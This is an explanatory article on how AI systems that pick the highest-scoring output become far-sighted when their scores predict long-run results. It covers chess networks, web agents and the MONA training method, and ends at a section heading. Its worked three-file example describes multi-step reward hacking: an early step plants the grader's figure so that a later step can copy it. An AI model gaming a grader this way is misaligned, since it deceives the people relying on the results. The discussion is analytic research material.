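# How scorers that predict long-run consequences make the choice of a single output far-sighted

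## What makes the choice of a single output short-sighted or far-sighted

Many AI systems generate several candidate outputs, give each a numerical score, and return the one with the highest score. This is called output selection. Chess programs do it with moves, software agents with commands, and some chatbots with draft replies. Under this rule, the choice depends only on the candidates' current scores, and nothing in the rule refers to what happens afterwards.

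Systems that follow this rule can still act for distant ends if their scores predict long-run consequences. A chess program may give up a rook for an advantage that appears fifteen moves later, although at the moment of the sacrifice it only compared numbers and took the largest. Taking the highest score is short-sighted if the score measures how good an output looks by itself, but far-sighted if it predicts how the whole game or task will end. When the score predicts the ending, what the system tends to choose depends on whose later steps the prediction assumes, and on whether an early step can raise its own score by setting up a later one.

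### Generator, scorer and selection rule

The generator proposes the candidates. In most current systems it is a language model that a program samples several times on the same prompt. The scorer gives each candidate the number that fixes its rank, and it may be a trained model, an ordinary program or a person. The selection rule turns the numbers into a choice. A myopic selection rule maximises the present score and adds nothing for scores at later steps. Write s for the state, meaning everything that has happened so far, and S(s, a) for the score of candidate a in that state. The rule is then:

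keep the candidate a, out of a₁, …, aₙ, for which S(s, a) is largest.

Foresight can enter at any of these points, starting with the generator. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a training method of the same name, gives the example of ordinary language models, which are trained to predict the next fragment of text yet write coherent paragraphs. A generator like that may offer candidates that are already the openings of longer plans. A scorer that checks only spelling will then return the opening of one of these plans, and the result's foresight will come entirely from the generator.

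*Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026) describes a method for steering a language model as it writes. The method chooses one step at a time, but its scorer takes later steps into account. For each candidate next step, the program generates several continuations, called rollouts, and averages their quality. The candidate's score is the expected gain in quality.

In other methods, the selection rule makes the choice far-sighted. Beam search, a common way of producing text, keeps the k highest-scoring partial texts at each step. *On the Depth between Beam Search and Exhaustive Search for Text Generation* (2023) describes a variant that ranks each partial text by its current score plus the highest score that any continuation can add within d further steps. The scorer is unchanged, but the rule now adds up scores from several steps. More lookahead tends to produce better results, but not always.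 Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which an agent that maximises only the next reward ends with a total of 91, while an agent that maximises the next two rewards takes the other branch and ends with −91. Perfect optimisation over the whole task never does worse than optimisation over a shorter horizon, but extending the horizon only part of the way can make the result worse.

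The division between the rule and the score is partly a matter of convention, since moving the lookahead term from the rule into the score leaves the same candidate on top. Either way, the choice depends on an assumption about the later steps. Averaging over sampled continuations assumes that those steps will be typical of the model that takes them, while using the highest reachable score assumes that they will be the best available. Two scorers that differ in this assumption can rank the candidates differently even if their assessments of the present situation are identical.

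*Selection vs Control*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, makes a related distinction. A selection process evaluates many explicit options and only its final output counts, while a controller follows a single path on which every decision changes what later decisions can achieve. A chess program is a controller with a selection process inside it, and so is any agent that applies output selection at every turn. Such a system can be measured by how high its chosen option scores and by what happens in the world after it acts on that option. The search inside it can only do as well as its model of the world allows.

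### Value, action value and advantage

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with rewards spread over a sequence of decisions, has exact terms for what a far-sighted score predicts. A policy π assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. When someone estimates how an action will turn out, they must assume some policy for the steps that follow; this is the continuation policy. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, set out the standard definitions for an agent built on a language model, where the state is the task description together with every earlier action and the environment's reply to it:

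V_π(s) = E_π[ r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + … given that s_t = s ]

Q_π(s, a) = E_π[ r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + … given that s_t = s and a_t = a ]

A_π(s, a) = Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s)

Here r_t is the reward at step t, E_π is the average over all possible outcomes under π, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that, when below 1, makes later rewards count for less. V is the value of a state under π, and Q, the action value, is the value of taking step a now and then following π. A, the advantage, is how much better step a is than what π achieves on average from the same state. Many tasks give a reward of 1 at the end for success and no reward otherwise. With γ = 1, the value is then the chance of success from the current state, and the action value is the chance of success if a comes next.

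*Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) gives an example with two actions, whose values are 1 and 2 and which the policy takes with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. The value of the state is the average of the action values under the policy, 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.7. Each action's advantage is its value minus this average, so the advantages are −0.7 and +0.3. Weighted by the policy's probabilities, the advantages sum to zero, and this holds for every policy because they are differences from the policy's average.

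Within one state, ranking by advantage and ranking by action value give the same winner, because advantage subtracts the same amount from every candidate's action value. The rankings can disagree when the candidates come from different states. For example, a step that lowers the chance of success from 95% to 90% has a higher action value than a step that raises it from 10% to 30%, but the first step's advantage is negative and the second's is positive. The choice of measure therefore matters to any method that compares partial solutions with different histories.

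How a scorer arrives at its estimate matters too. A rollout score comes from playing out continuations and using their results, whereas a forecast score comes from judging the likely consequences without playing out or observing what follows. Much current practice falls in between. Developers play out many continuations in advance and fit a model to the results, as *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) describes. The model plays nothing out at the moment of choice, but its scores are based on the results of those earlier continuations.

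An estimate's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well it ranks candidates. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case in which the estimated score of a partial text is the true value of the text without its last symbol. This estimate is never wrong by more than a factor of two, but it gives every candidate for the next symbol the same score, so it is useless for choosing among them. Selection depends on the differences between candidates from the same state, which can be small compared with the values.

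### Why the best next step can improve the whole course

The policy improvement theorem explains how a one-step rule can serve a long-run end. Suppose a system has so far followed policy π. Replace π by a new policy π′ that takes, in every state, the step with the highest action value under π. Then

V_π′(s) ≥ V_π(s) in every state s.

The proof is short. The value V_π(s) is an average of the action values Q_π(s, a) over the steps that π might take, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. Write s′ for the state to which the highest-valued step leads. This gives

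V_π(s) ≤ max Q_π(s, a) = E[ r + γ V_π(s′) ].

In words, taking the best step once and then returning to π does at least as well as following π throughout. The same inequality holds at s′, so we can replace V_π(s′) with the larger quantity, then do the same at the next state, and so on. After k rounds, the right-hand side is the expected reward from following π′ for k steps and π afterward. As k grows, the part that still depends on π shrinks to zero, leaving V_π′(s).

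*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes the new policy as a one-step lookahead on the current value function. The rule covers one step, and the value function covers everything after it. The textbook adds that if the new policy is no better than the old one in any state, the old one was already optimal. One can therefore repeat the procedure, re-estimating values under each new policy, until nothing improves.

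A single round is guaranteed only to improve on π, and Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which the result is still far from the best. In a version with ten binary digits, a string that begins with 1 always earns 1/16. A string that begins with 0 earns 1 if its last five digits are all 0, and nothing otherwise. The continuation policy picks digits at random, so an opening 0 leads to the full reward one time in 32 and has a value of 1/32, while an opening 1 has a value of 1/16. The rule therefore chooses 1 and earns 1/16. This beats random digits, which average 3/64, as the theorem requires, but a system that opened with 0 and then chose its digits well would have earned 1. The value estimates were exact, but they assumed that the remaining digits would be picked at random.

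Real scorers also make errors, and the theorem allows for some of them. Take a task of finite length with γ = 1. Along any path that the new policy follows, the advantage of each step is, on average, the reward for that step plus the value of the next state minus the value of the present one. When these are added up, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total reward minus the value of the starting state. So the new policy's expected gain over π equals the expected sum of the advantages of the steps it takes. Bhandari and colleagues similarly prove that selection with an imperfect scorer does at least as well as the generator alone if the chosen steps have a non-negative advantage on average over the states that the new policy itself visits, so some choices can be bad if others make up for them.

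Bhandari and colleagues also tested this on 89 tasks in a computer terminal. At every turn, one language model, the generator, proposed four or eight candidate commands, and a second, the selector, picked the one most likely to make genuine progress towards completing the task. Only that command ran. The success rate of the generator Qwen3.6-35B rose from 47.5% to 52.8% with four candidates and 55.2% with eight. For the larger K2-Horizon-375B, it rose from 73.3% to 77.9% and 76.7% respectively. Runs took 40 to 50% fewer turns. The result fits the theorem, but two features of the experiment weaken it as evidence. Bhandari and colleagues used only selectors that were more capable than the generators. They also didn't ask the selector to estimate how the generator would fare after each command, so its choices may reflect its own idea of how to do the task.

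Two results in the appendix of *MONA* apply the theorem to training. Under MONA an agent learns from a reward for each action by itself, with nothing passed back from later steps. The reward is a sum, r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a). The first term is what the environment pays at once. The second is an overseer's approval, an estimate of how far the action improves future prospects. Now let the approval equal the expected value of the next state under some policy π. The sum is then the action value Q_π(s, a), and an agent that maximises it carries out one round of policy improvement on π. Farquhar and colleagues, who take the underlying theorem from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* by Sutton and Barto (2018), draw these conclusions:

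- Theorem C.3: if π is an optimal policy, the agent that results from the one-step training is optimal too.
- Theorem C.4: if π is the policy of an expert, the agent does at least as well as the expert from every state.

The MONA paper describes imitating the expert as a zero-step improvement and MONA as a one-step improvement. Both theorems assume exact values and perfect optimisation, so they show what one-step training can achieve but not what it will achieve in practice. "Optimal" in Theorem C.3 also means optimal for the reward the environment gives. If that reward measures the wrong thing, an approval that is ideal in this sense leads the agent to the wrong thing, even though the approval predicts long-run consequences perfectly.

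### An example with three candidates

Take a job with two steps. In the first, a system prepares a data file. In the second, it analyses the file and reports a figure, and an automatic grader compares the report with the figure on record and returns a measured result between 0 and 1. The generator offers three files. A has handsome formatting but lacks records that the analysis needs. B is plainer and complete. C is untidy, and a leftover column in it contains the very figure that the grader has on record. (The job and its numbers are invented.)

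A scorer that looks only at the file gives A 0.9, B 0.6 and C 0.5 for local quality, and the rule keeps A.

A scorer that predicts the measured result under the present continuation policy, meaning the analyst system as it now behaves, gives A 0.3 and B 0.7. The score of C depends on what the second step does with the leftover column. If the analyst copies the figure, the measured result is 1.0; if it works honestly from the untidy file, the result is 0.4. With p for the chance that it copies,

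value of C = p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 0.4 = 0.4 + 0.6p.

The current analyst copies one time in ten, so C's expected score is 0.46 and the rule keeps B. This requires a good estimate, however. A scorer that plays out only one continuation per candidate will give C a score of 1.0 one time in ten, and C will then probably win by luck.

If output selection also governs the second step, the later choices maximise the measured result too. Every file then gains value. A rises to 0.5 and B to 0.8 because the analysis is better, while C rises to 1.0 because the highest-scoring second step copies the figure. The rule therefore keeps C. Repeated policy improvement leads to the same choice. The first round keeps B and improves the second step. Re-estimating the values under the improved policy then gives 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, so C now wins even though the file has not changed.

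Keeping the continuation policy fixed at its present behaviour does not make C harmless, because the first output can influence what a fixed policy does. Let C′ be a version of C with the leftover column moved to the front under the heading "final result". The analyst is the same system as before, but on this file it copies the figure eight times in ten. C′ is therefore worth 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88, which beats B's 0.7. If the analyst copies the figure with probability p, the file is worth 0.4 + 0.6p, so it beats B whenever p is above 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues observed a frozen model being influenced in this way in an experiment with loan applications.

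If a person forecasts the result without playing anything out and doesn't notice the column, they rate both C and C′ at 0.4, the score that honest work on an untidy file would earn. They keep B.

| What the score measures | A | B | C | C′ | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local quality | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| Measured result, present continuation policy | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.46 | 0.88 | B, or C′ if it is on offer |
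| Measured result, later steps also maximise it | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | C or C′ |
| Forecast that misses the exploit | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | B |

The selection rule is identical in all four rows.

Finally, suppose that a copied figure is worth nothing to the people who ordered the analysis, while honest work is worth the reward the grader gives it. The true value of C′ is then 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, compared with 0.36 for C, 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B. An accurate prediction of the measured result therefore ranks C′ first, although its true value is the lowest. The forecaster underestimates the measured results of both C and C′, but makes the better choice because of a failure to notice the column. A forecaster who does notice it will rank C′ first if the task is to predict the grader's reward, and last if the task is to judge what the work will be worth.

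In the example, an early step scores higher because of what a later step will do with it. This can be called a cross-step incentive, and it is neutral in itself. It also raises B's score, since a complete file scores 0.7 only because someone will analyse it, and without such incentives no system could prepare for later steps. With C and C′, the same mechanism rewards preparation for cheating. Farquhar and colleagues call it multi-step reward hacking when an undesired strategy earns a high return through at least two steps that are jointly necessary and individually insufficient. Both steps are necessary here because the leftover column by itself scores 0.4, and the analyst cannot copy a figure that is not in the file.

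A local scorer can also keep an output that leads to later copying by accident, without creating an incentive for the copying. If the untidy file happened to have a local quality of 0.95, the scorer would keep it and the copying would follow, but no part of C's score would have come from the copying. Farquhar and colleagues accept that one-step training can find the first half of an exploit by chance in this way, but they argue that this is much less dangerous than optimisation that searches for one. In their causal diagram, an agent has an incentive to control a later state only if a path of arrows leads from its present action through that state to something it receives reward for. There is no such path through the later steps if the score is a forecast made before they happen, but there is one if the score is computed from what happened in those steps, even when the rule that uses the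 score is myopic.

### What the generator must supply

Output selection can only keep what the generator proposes. The simplest form is best-of-n: sample n complete candidates from one generator and keep the one with the highest score. If a single draw produces a particular candidate with probability q, the chance that this candidate appears at least once in n independent draws is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

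If each sample has a probability q = 0.01 of being the candidate, the candidate appears among 16 samples about 15% of the time and among 256 samples about 92% of the time. It takes 69 samples to have an even chance of including it. With q = 0.0001, even 256 samples include the candidate only about 2.5% of the time.

The limit applies to both brilliant candidates and exploits. If one file in a hundred from the generator is like C′, a system that draws 16 files and scores them by the measured result under the present continuation policy will usually return something like B. With 256 draws, the same system will return C′ about nine times in ten, so the wider search raises the measured result but lowers the true one. Bhandari and colleagues cite earlier work on imperfect reward models to warn that drawing more samples is not always an improvement. In their own results for K2-Horizon, eight candidates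 did slightly worse than four, but the difference is too small to be conclusive, and more of the eight-candidate runs hit the time limit.

A small n is less of a safeguard when selection happens at every turn than when it happens once, because the draws add up. An agent that works for 40 turns with four candidates per turn makes 160 draws. If each draw has a 1% chance of containing the first half of some exploit, at least one such draw will appear in about 80% of runs.

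Training loosens the limit further when it reinforces high-scoring outputs, because it changes the generator. A high-scoring candidate that starts with a probability of 0.01 becomes more probable each time it turns up, and after enough rounds the generator may produce it on most draws. Output selection alone would leave that probability at 0.01, however often the candidate was chosen.

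## Chess programs that choose one move by its predicted result

In chess, the generator can list every legal move, usually about 30 per position, so the quality of the choice depends entirely on the scorer. Most strong chess programs score a move by searching through many sequences of moves and replies that could follow it and assessing the positions at the end. A searchless program instead uses a trained neural network during play to predict the result of each move, then plays the move with the best prediction.

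In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) trained networks to predict the evaluations of Stockfish, one of the strongest search-based chess programs, and then had the networks play without search. They released the training data as ChessBench.

### How the network learned to score moves

Ruoss and colleagues downloaded 10 million games from the website Lichess and extracted every position. Stockfish 16 then spent 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move in each position, which produced 15.3 billion scored moves. A single copy of Stockfish would have taken about 8,864 days to do this.

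Stockfish gives its evaluations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The researchers converted them to win percentages with a standard formula from Lichess:

win % = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

An even position converts to 50%, an advantage of one pawn to 59%, and an advantage of five pawns to 86%. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of centipawns. The researchers recorded these cases as 100%, however long the mate would take.

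The network receives a position and one legal move, and predicts the win percentage. Its output is a probability for each of 128 equal intervals between 0 and 100%, and the move's score is the mean of that distribution. With z for the win percentage of an interval, the rule is:

play the legal move a for which Q̂(s, a) = Σ p(z | s, a) × z is largest.

This selection rule is myopic, and all of the network's foresight comes from the Stockfish searches that produced its training labels. The researchers shuffled the positions, so the network never learned from a game as a sequence, and its training did not use the results of its own later moves.

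Each score is an estimated action value with Stockfish as the continuation policy, because the search behind each label assumes that both sides will keep choosing the moves Stockfish rates best. In an actual game, however, the network chooses its side's later moves, and it is weaker than Stockfish.

### How well it played

The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 over 174 games against humans, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. In 228 other games, almost all against programs, its rating was 2299. These are Elo ratings, so a player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score about 64%, and a player rated 400 points above about 91%. The network also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, which counted as solved only if every move was correct. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data, so memorisation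 explains little of this result.

The researchers suggest three reasons for the gap of almost 600 points between the two ratings. Humans and programs seldom play each other on Lichess, so their ratings may not share a scale. Programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely. Humans also tend to resign lost games, whereas programs play on until the opponent has completed the win. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for searchless networks because nobody has tested one at classical time controls. Apart from online blitz, they know of only one record of such a network playing a human. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a network from the Leela Chess Zero project beat a player rated above 2100 by 5–0.

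The games contain long-range play. In one, the 270M network gave up two pawns because White's bishop could then not stop another pawn from promoting. This cross-step incentive is harmless because the score predicts winning, which is also what the players want.

The network also made mistakes that a short search would have caught. Because the rule takes the largest of some 30 estimates, one serious overestimate is enough to cause a blunder. In a game that chess masters analysed for Ruoss and colleagues, the network captured a pawn with its bishop and lost the bishop after a single pawn move. Most of its losses to other programs each resulted from one such error. In another game, it scored a rook capture as good for Black, but Stockfish's evaluation favoured White, and the masters agreed. One move later, the network's own predictions favoured White too, so its first score had relied on a future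 that it no longer predicted.

### Value, policy and search compared

Ruoss and colleagues also entered AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero in the tournament. DeepMind trained AlphaZero through games against itself, and Leela Chess Zero is an open-source project based on the same method. Each uses a network with two outputs. The policy output gives a probability for each move, and the value output predicts the result of the game. In policy-only play, the program runs the network once and plays the most probable move. In value-only play, it runs the network on the position after each legal move and plays the move with the best predicted result. The full programs combine both outputs in a search, which used 400 simulations per move in this tournament.

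| Program | Policy only | Value only | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, tournament Elo | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| AlphaZero, puzzles solved | 56.1% | 82.0% | 95.6% |
| Leela, tournament Elo | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Leela, puzzles solved | 88.6% | 95.9% | 99.6% |

On the same scale, the 270M network scored 2299. Stockfish scored 2711 when it used the procedure that had produced the training labels, so the network reproduced much of that strength but was about 400 points behind.

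Value-only play beat policy-only play by 215 points for AlphaZero and 126 for Leela. The same network produces both the value and the policy, but value-only play also looks one move ahead using the exact rules of chess and runs the network about 30 times instead of once. The gap therefore reflects this lookahead and extra computation as well as any advantage of predicting results over predicting moves.

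A puzzle in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) shows how the lookahead can help. A Leela network's value output gave the side to move a 71.8% chance of losing from the puzzle's starting position. When the network scored the position after each legal move, it gave a rook sacrifice that wins the queen a 99.5% chance of winning, and every alternative at least a 91% chance of losing. Choosing the move with the best score therefore finds the right move, even though the network misjudged the starting position.

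Search added another 478 Elo points for AlphaZero and 440 for Leela, an expected score of about 93% against the same network without search. A single prediction therefore misses a lot, even after one move of lookahead. Avoiding search doesn't necessarily save time either. In Ruoss and colleagues' setup, Leela took about 117 milliseconds per move with either value-only play or full search, because the value-only version evaluated the legal moves one after another.

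The advantage of value-only play depends on the network and the test. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024), the project's reply to the DeepMind work, reports an advantage of about 150 Elo on puzzles. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) found smaller gaps in tournament play: 2466 against 2374 for a new Leela network, and 2168 against 2096 for an older type. They estimate that value-only play needs 20 times as much computation.

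### Is it better to predict results or to imitate moves?

Ruoss and colleagues compared training targets more directly by training three versions of a smaller network, with 9 million parameters, on the same games. The first predicted action values. The second predicted state values, so the program had to play each candidate move and choose the one that led to the position with the lowest score for the opponent. The third imitated Stockfish by predicting its top move. The action-value network solved 83.3% of the puzzles, the state-value network 77.5% and the imitator 65.7%.

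But the action-value network was trained on far more data, because each position gives about 30 action values and only one state value and one best move. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with 40 million training examples for each network. In a tournament before this change, the action-value network had finished 492 points above the imitator and the state-value network 257 points above it. With equal data, the leads were 252 and 264 points, a difference within the margin of error, so the action-value network's earlier lead over the state-value network was largely due to more data.

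The imitator stayed about 250 points behind, but this doesn't show that predicting results is better in itself. A label that names only the best move contains less information, because it doesn't distinguish a near-equal second choice from a losing blunder. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that training the imitator on Stockfish's full distribution over moves would close most of the gap, though they didn't test this. The imitator also ran once per position, while its rivals ran once per legal move.

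### Winning moves that do not add up to a win

The scores were least useful when the program was winning easily, a problem that Ruoss and colleagues call indecisiveness. In one game against a human, their 9M network could have forced mate in three with a knight check on h6, but it played a knight check on d6 that forced mate in five. Both moves belonged in the highest interval, so the training labels did not rank the faster mate higher.

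Very large advantages also get nearly the same score when there is no forced mate. The top interval begins at 99.2%, a lead of about 13 pawns by the formula above, and every larger lead falls into the same interval. When several moves have nearly equal scores, tiny prediction errors determine which one the program chooses, and these errors are unrelated to how quickly each move wins.

One slow move does little harm, but a series of them can. The program may begin one winning manoeuvre, switch to another on the next move, and then switch back, because it chooses each move without any record of its earlier ones. Each move can be correct by its score while the game gets no closer to its end. Every extra move also adds a risk of throwing away the win. If that risk were 1% per move, 50 extra moves would throw away the win about 40% of the time. The researchers report that the program sometimes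 failed to take a virtually guaranteed win, and warn that it could draw or even lose such games.

Mate in three and mate in five both get a 100% label, which is right if Stockfish plays the remaining moves, since it will carry out either mate. If the network plays them, the label is too high, and mate in three is safer because it leaves fewer opportunities for error. Scores for steps in a maths solution similarly depend on which solver continues from them.

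The policy improvement theorem does not guarantee that the program will finish a won game. Its proof requires the predicted later reward to arrive eventually, but a program that keeps choosing among moves scored at 100% can postpone the win at every turn. If the scores were exact, the drawing rules of chess would limit the delay, because a move that allowed a draw would score lower. The network's scores are not exact, and its input omits earlier positions, so it cannot detect a draw by threefold repetition. Ruoss and colleagues added a check that scores any move completing such a repetition at 50%. This stops the program from completing the repetition itself, but it can still reach a position where the opponent can force one.

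To fix indecisiveness, the program checks the scores with Stockfish whenever the network predicts a chance of winning above 99% for all of its top five moves, and then plays whichever of the five Stockfish ranks highest. In these positions Stockfish does choose the later moves, as the training labels assumed. This qualifies the claim that the program plays without search, because Stockfish, which does search, helps it finish won games.

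Leela's developers dealt with a similar problem by predicting how long the game would last. In *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?*, a user on the forum TalkChess complained that Leela gave away pieces in won endgames and played properly only when the fifty-move rule threatened a draw. This is one person's account, but the version described used search, which suggests that search alone does not fix the problem if all winning moves count the same. Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) announced support for a "moves left head", an additional output that predicts the remaining length of the game. The developers hoped it would make the search take shorter routes to a win.

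For positions with few pieces, endgame tables store the exact result and a distance to the next capture or pawn move. According to python-chess' *Syzygy endgame tablebase probing*, choosing moves by this distance guarantees that a player wins a won position. The player can choose each move separately, without remembering a plan, as long as every move makes measurable progress toward the win.

Discounting would also break the ties. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 per move, mate in three would be worth 0.970 and mate in five 0.951. But a discounted score can favour a quick, risky win over a slow, certain one.

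### Searchless chess since 2024

Later networks have overtaken the DeepMind model. Monroe and colleagues ran a tournament with the 270M network's rating fixed at 2299 as a reference point. Their new Leela network scored 2374 while running once per move and using about 1/56 of the computation. Independent tests have also raised doubts about the original finding that larger networks always play better. *CHSM8* (2026) rates the middle-sized of the three DeepMind networks highest against Stockfish, with 2403 for 9 million parameters, 2584 for 136 million and 2505 for 270 million. These ratings come from a different test, so their absolute level can't be compared with the tournament figures.

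Some researchers have moved the lookahead into the network. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) describes DiffuSearch, which chooses a move using information about future play from a diffusion model, a type of network that refines its output over several passes. Explicit search still helps. In the *CHSM8* tests, a program called ChessLFM gained about 310 points from a search three moves deep, but took roughly 30 times as long per move. When Monroe and colleagues put their network into a version of the full Leela program that already used search, the program gained more than 100 points.

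Miłosz and colleagues tried to remove the mismatch between the player that training assumes and the player that makes the moves. Leela's policy output learns from the choices of a search, and its value output from the results of games played with search, but a searchless program has to manage without one. They therefore trained a Leela network further on games that it played against itself without search. With v for the predicted score of the side to move, they estimated the advantage of a move from s to s′ as

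A(s, a) = (1 − v(s′)) − v(s).

The subtraction from 1 is needed because the opponent moves next. As training continued, v also learned from the games played without search, which brought the policy it assumed for the rest of the game closer to that of the actual player.

The best version rated only 16.6 points above the original, with a margin of error of 8.3. In 1,000 games against the original, it won 361, drew 318 and lost 321. Miłosz and colleagues say that picking the best of many versions probably exaggerates the improvement. The training lasted only 2,000 steps, so it is unclear whether the mismatch matters little or takes longer to correct.

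Miłosz and colleagues also trained the same network directly on puzzle solutions. Its accuracy on new puzzles rose from 93.85% to 96.80%, but its playing strength fell by 258 points, and it lost 730 of 1,000 games to the original. They attribute the fall to training on a fixed set of outside positions instead of positions from the network's own games. High puzzle scores, including the DeepMind network's 95.4%, are therefore weak evidence of how well a program will play a whole game.

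## Agents and research tools that choose plans by their predicted results

A chess program can compute exactly which position each legal move leads to, so it only has to predict the result of the game. A web agent, a program that carries out tasks on websites, cannot reliably tell in advance what page a click will open, so it has to predict the page as well. However, it can choose one action, check the real page and choose again. Tools for planning research compare descriptions of whole methods and predict which would do better in experiments that may take weeks. Web agents and research tools can both use output selection, but choosing a method determines far more of what happens afterward than choosing a click does.

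### A web agent that simulates the next page

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, built WebDreamer, a web agent that simulates the consequences of its candidate actions before it takes one. It relies on a world model, a model that predicts the state an action will lead to. The agent repeats four steps:

1. **Propose.** A language model receives the task and a screenshot of the page, and samples several actions, such as clicking a link or typing into a box. A second pass removes candidates that look irrelevant.
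2. **Simulate.** The world model writes a short description of how the page would change after each action. To look further ahead, a language model proposes a follow-up action on the simulated page, and the world model describes its effect too.
3. **Score.** GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, rates each simulated course as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). The program averages the ratings over several simulations of the same action.
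4. **Execute.** The program takes the highest-scoring action in the real browser, and the cycle starts again from the page that actually appears.

In one illustration, an agent can click "Office Products", click "Electronics" or type "Disk" into a text box. The program simulates two steps for each option. "Electronics" gets the highest score, 0.8, so the agent clicks it. The agent then discards the simulated second step and chooses again.

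The score is a coarse forecast of success. One action may leave a 90% chance of finishing the task and another a 55% chance, yet both may count as "on track", and only variation between the ratings can separate them. The continuation policy is also vague, because a language model takes the simulated steps but "on track" doesn't specify who will take the remaining steps or how well.

Gu and colleagues compared WebDreamer with a reactive agent, which picks each action without simulating anything, and with tree search, which tries out actions on the site itself and backtracks when a path looks poor. The success rates below were measured with GPT-4o as the world model.

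| Test | Reactive agent | WebDreamer | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena, 233 tasks | 17.6% | 23.6% | 26.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web, 100 tasks | 26.0% | 37.0% | not feasible |
| Mind2Web-Live, 104 tasks | 20.2% | 25.0% | not feasible |

VisualWebArena runs on private copies of websites, which the program can reset whenever the search backtracks. The other two tests use live websites, which nobody can reset after the agent submits an order or creates an account. Tree search leads on VisualWebArena by six tasks, which could easily be chance. WebDreamer leads the reactive agent there by only 14 tasks, but it also leads on both live tests. WebDreamer takes about three to four minutes per task, compared with 12 to 16 for tree search and little more than one for the reactive agent.

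Part of the gain could have come simply from comparing several candidate actions. To check this, Gu and colleagues removed the simulation and had the scorer rate the actions directly. On the shopping tasks, this did only slightly better than the reactive agent and much worse than the full system. The quality of the world model also mattered. With the small model Qwen2-VL-7B as the world model, success on VisualWebArena was 17.2%, no better than without lookahead. After the same model was trained on 3.1 million web interactions that involved no simulated users, success reached 21.9%.

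### Looking further ahead

All these results come from simulating a single step. Gu and colleagues also tried two and three steps on Online-Mind2Web, and WebDreamer still beat the reactive agent, but by less. The language model tended to propose follow-up actions that suited the task but did not exist on the simulated page. Every simulated plan then seemed to be going well, so the scores no longer separated good first actions from bad ones.

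Planners for physical control tasks show a similar pattern over longer horizons. *HaM-World* (2026) describes a planner that, like WebDreamer, replans from a real observation at every step. On each of the four tasks tested, its best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps. With a horizon of 20 steps, its results on three of the tasks were 9% to 86% worse than with its normal setting of six, because prediction errors compounded.

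Short planning horizons hurt performance when the environment is predictable. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) tested agents in deterministic environments with a clear structure. Agents that scored one step at a time left the correct path early and seldom recovered, while agents that explicitly looked ahead and scored whole trajectories stayed on it much longer. A longer horizon therefore seems to help only as far as the predicted states are reliable.

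### Web agents after WebDreamer

A simulated page can be mostly accurate but omit the detail that distinguishes two actions. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) describes how to train a world model to include that detail. The world model describes the page it expects after an action. A judge, which is another language model, is given this description and two real pages, one that followed the action and one that followed a different action. The world model is rewarded if the judge correctly identifies which page the description fits. On new examples, the judge correctly matched 80.8% of this model's descriptions, compared with 74.5% of those from WebDreamer's trained model. For a model trained on the same data to reproduce the full structure of the next page, the figure was 47.8%, about what guessing would give.

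The researchers then tested the world model inside an agent, with GPT-4o proposing and choosing the actions. On the WebArena-Lite tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 13.9% of the time when it proposed one action per step, 21.8% when it chose among five of its own proposals, and 28.5% when it also saw the pages the world model predicted. More than half of the gain came from choosing among several proposals, whereas Gu and colleagues found that this helped little without simulation. The experiment did not include tree search.

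Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *WebWorld*, found much less benefit from lookahead. They trained a simulator on more than a million web interactions and used it to choose actions on MiniWob, whose tasks take about four steps on average. GPT-4o scored 64.3% without lookahead and between 63.8% and 67.5% with it, depending on the simulator and judge. The standard error of the first figure is about two points, so most of these differences could be noise. Lookahead may also help less on such short tasks because there is little to predict. Xiao and colleagues conclude that simulators are more valuable for producing training data. Training on this data raised one small agent's success rate on WebArena from 9.8% to 20.7%.

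An agent that must decide when to use predictions may not benefit from them, even when they are accurate. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave agents an exact copy of a game or robotics environment in which to try actions first. Many models seldom used the copy, and most models outside the GPT-5 family did worse on average with it than without it. WebDreamer avoids the problem of infrequent use because its program simulates every candidate that passes the initial filter. *Computer-Using World Model* (2026) applies the same fixed procedure to Word, Excel and PowerPoint, where mistakes can also be hard to reverse.

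### Predicting which research idea will work

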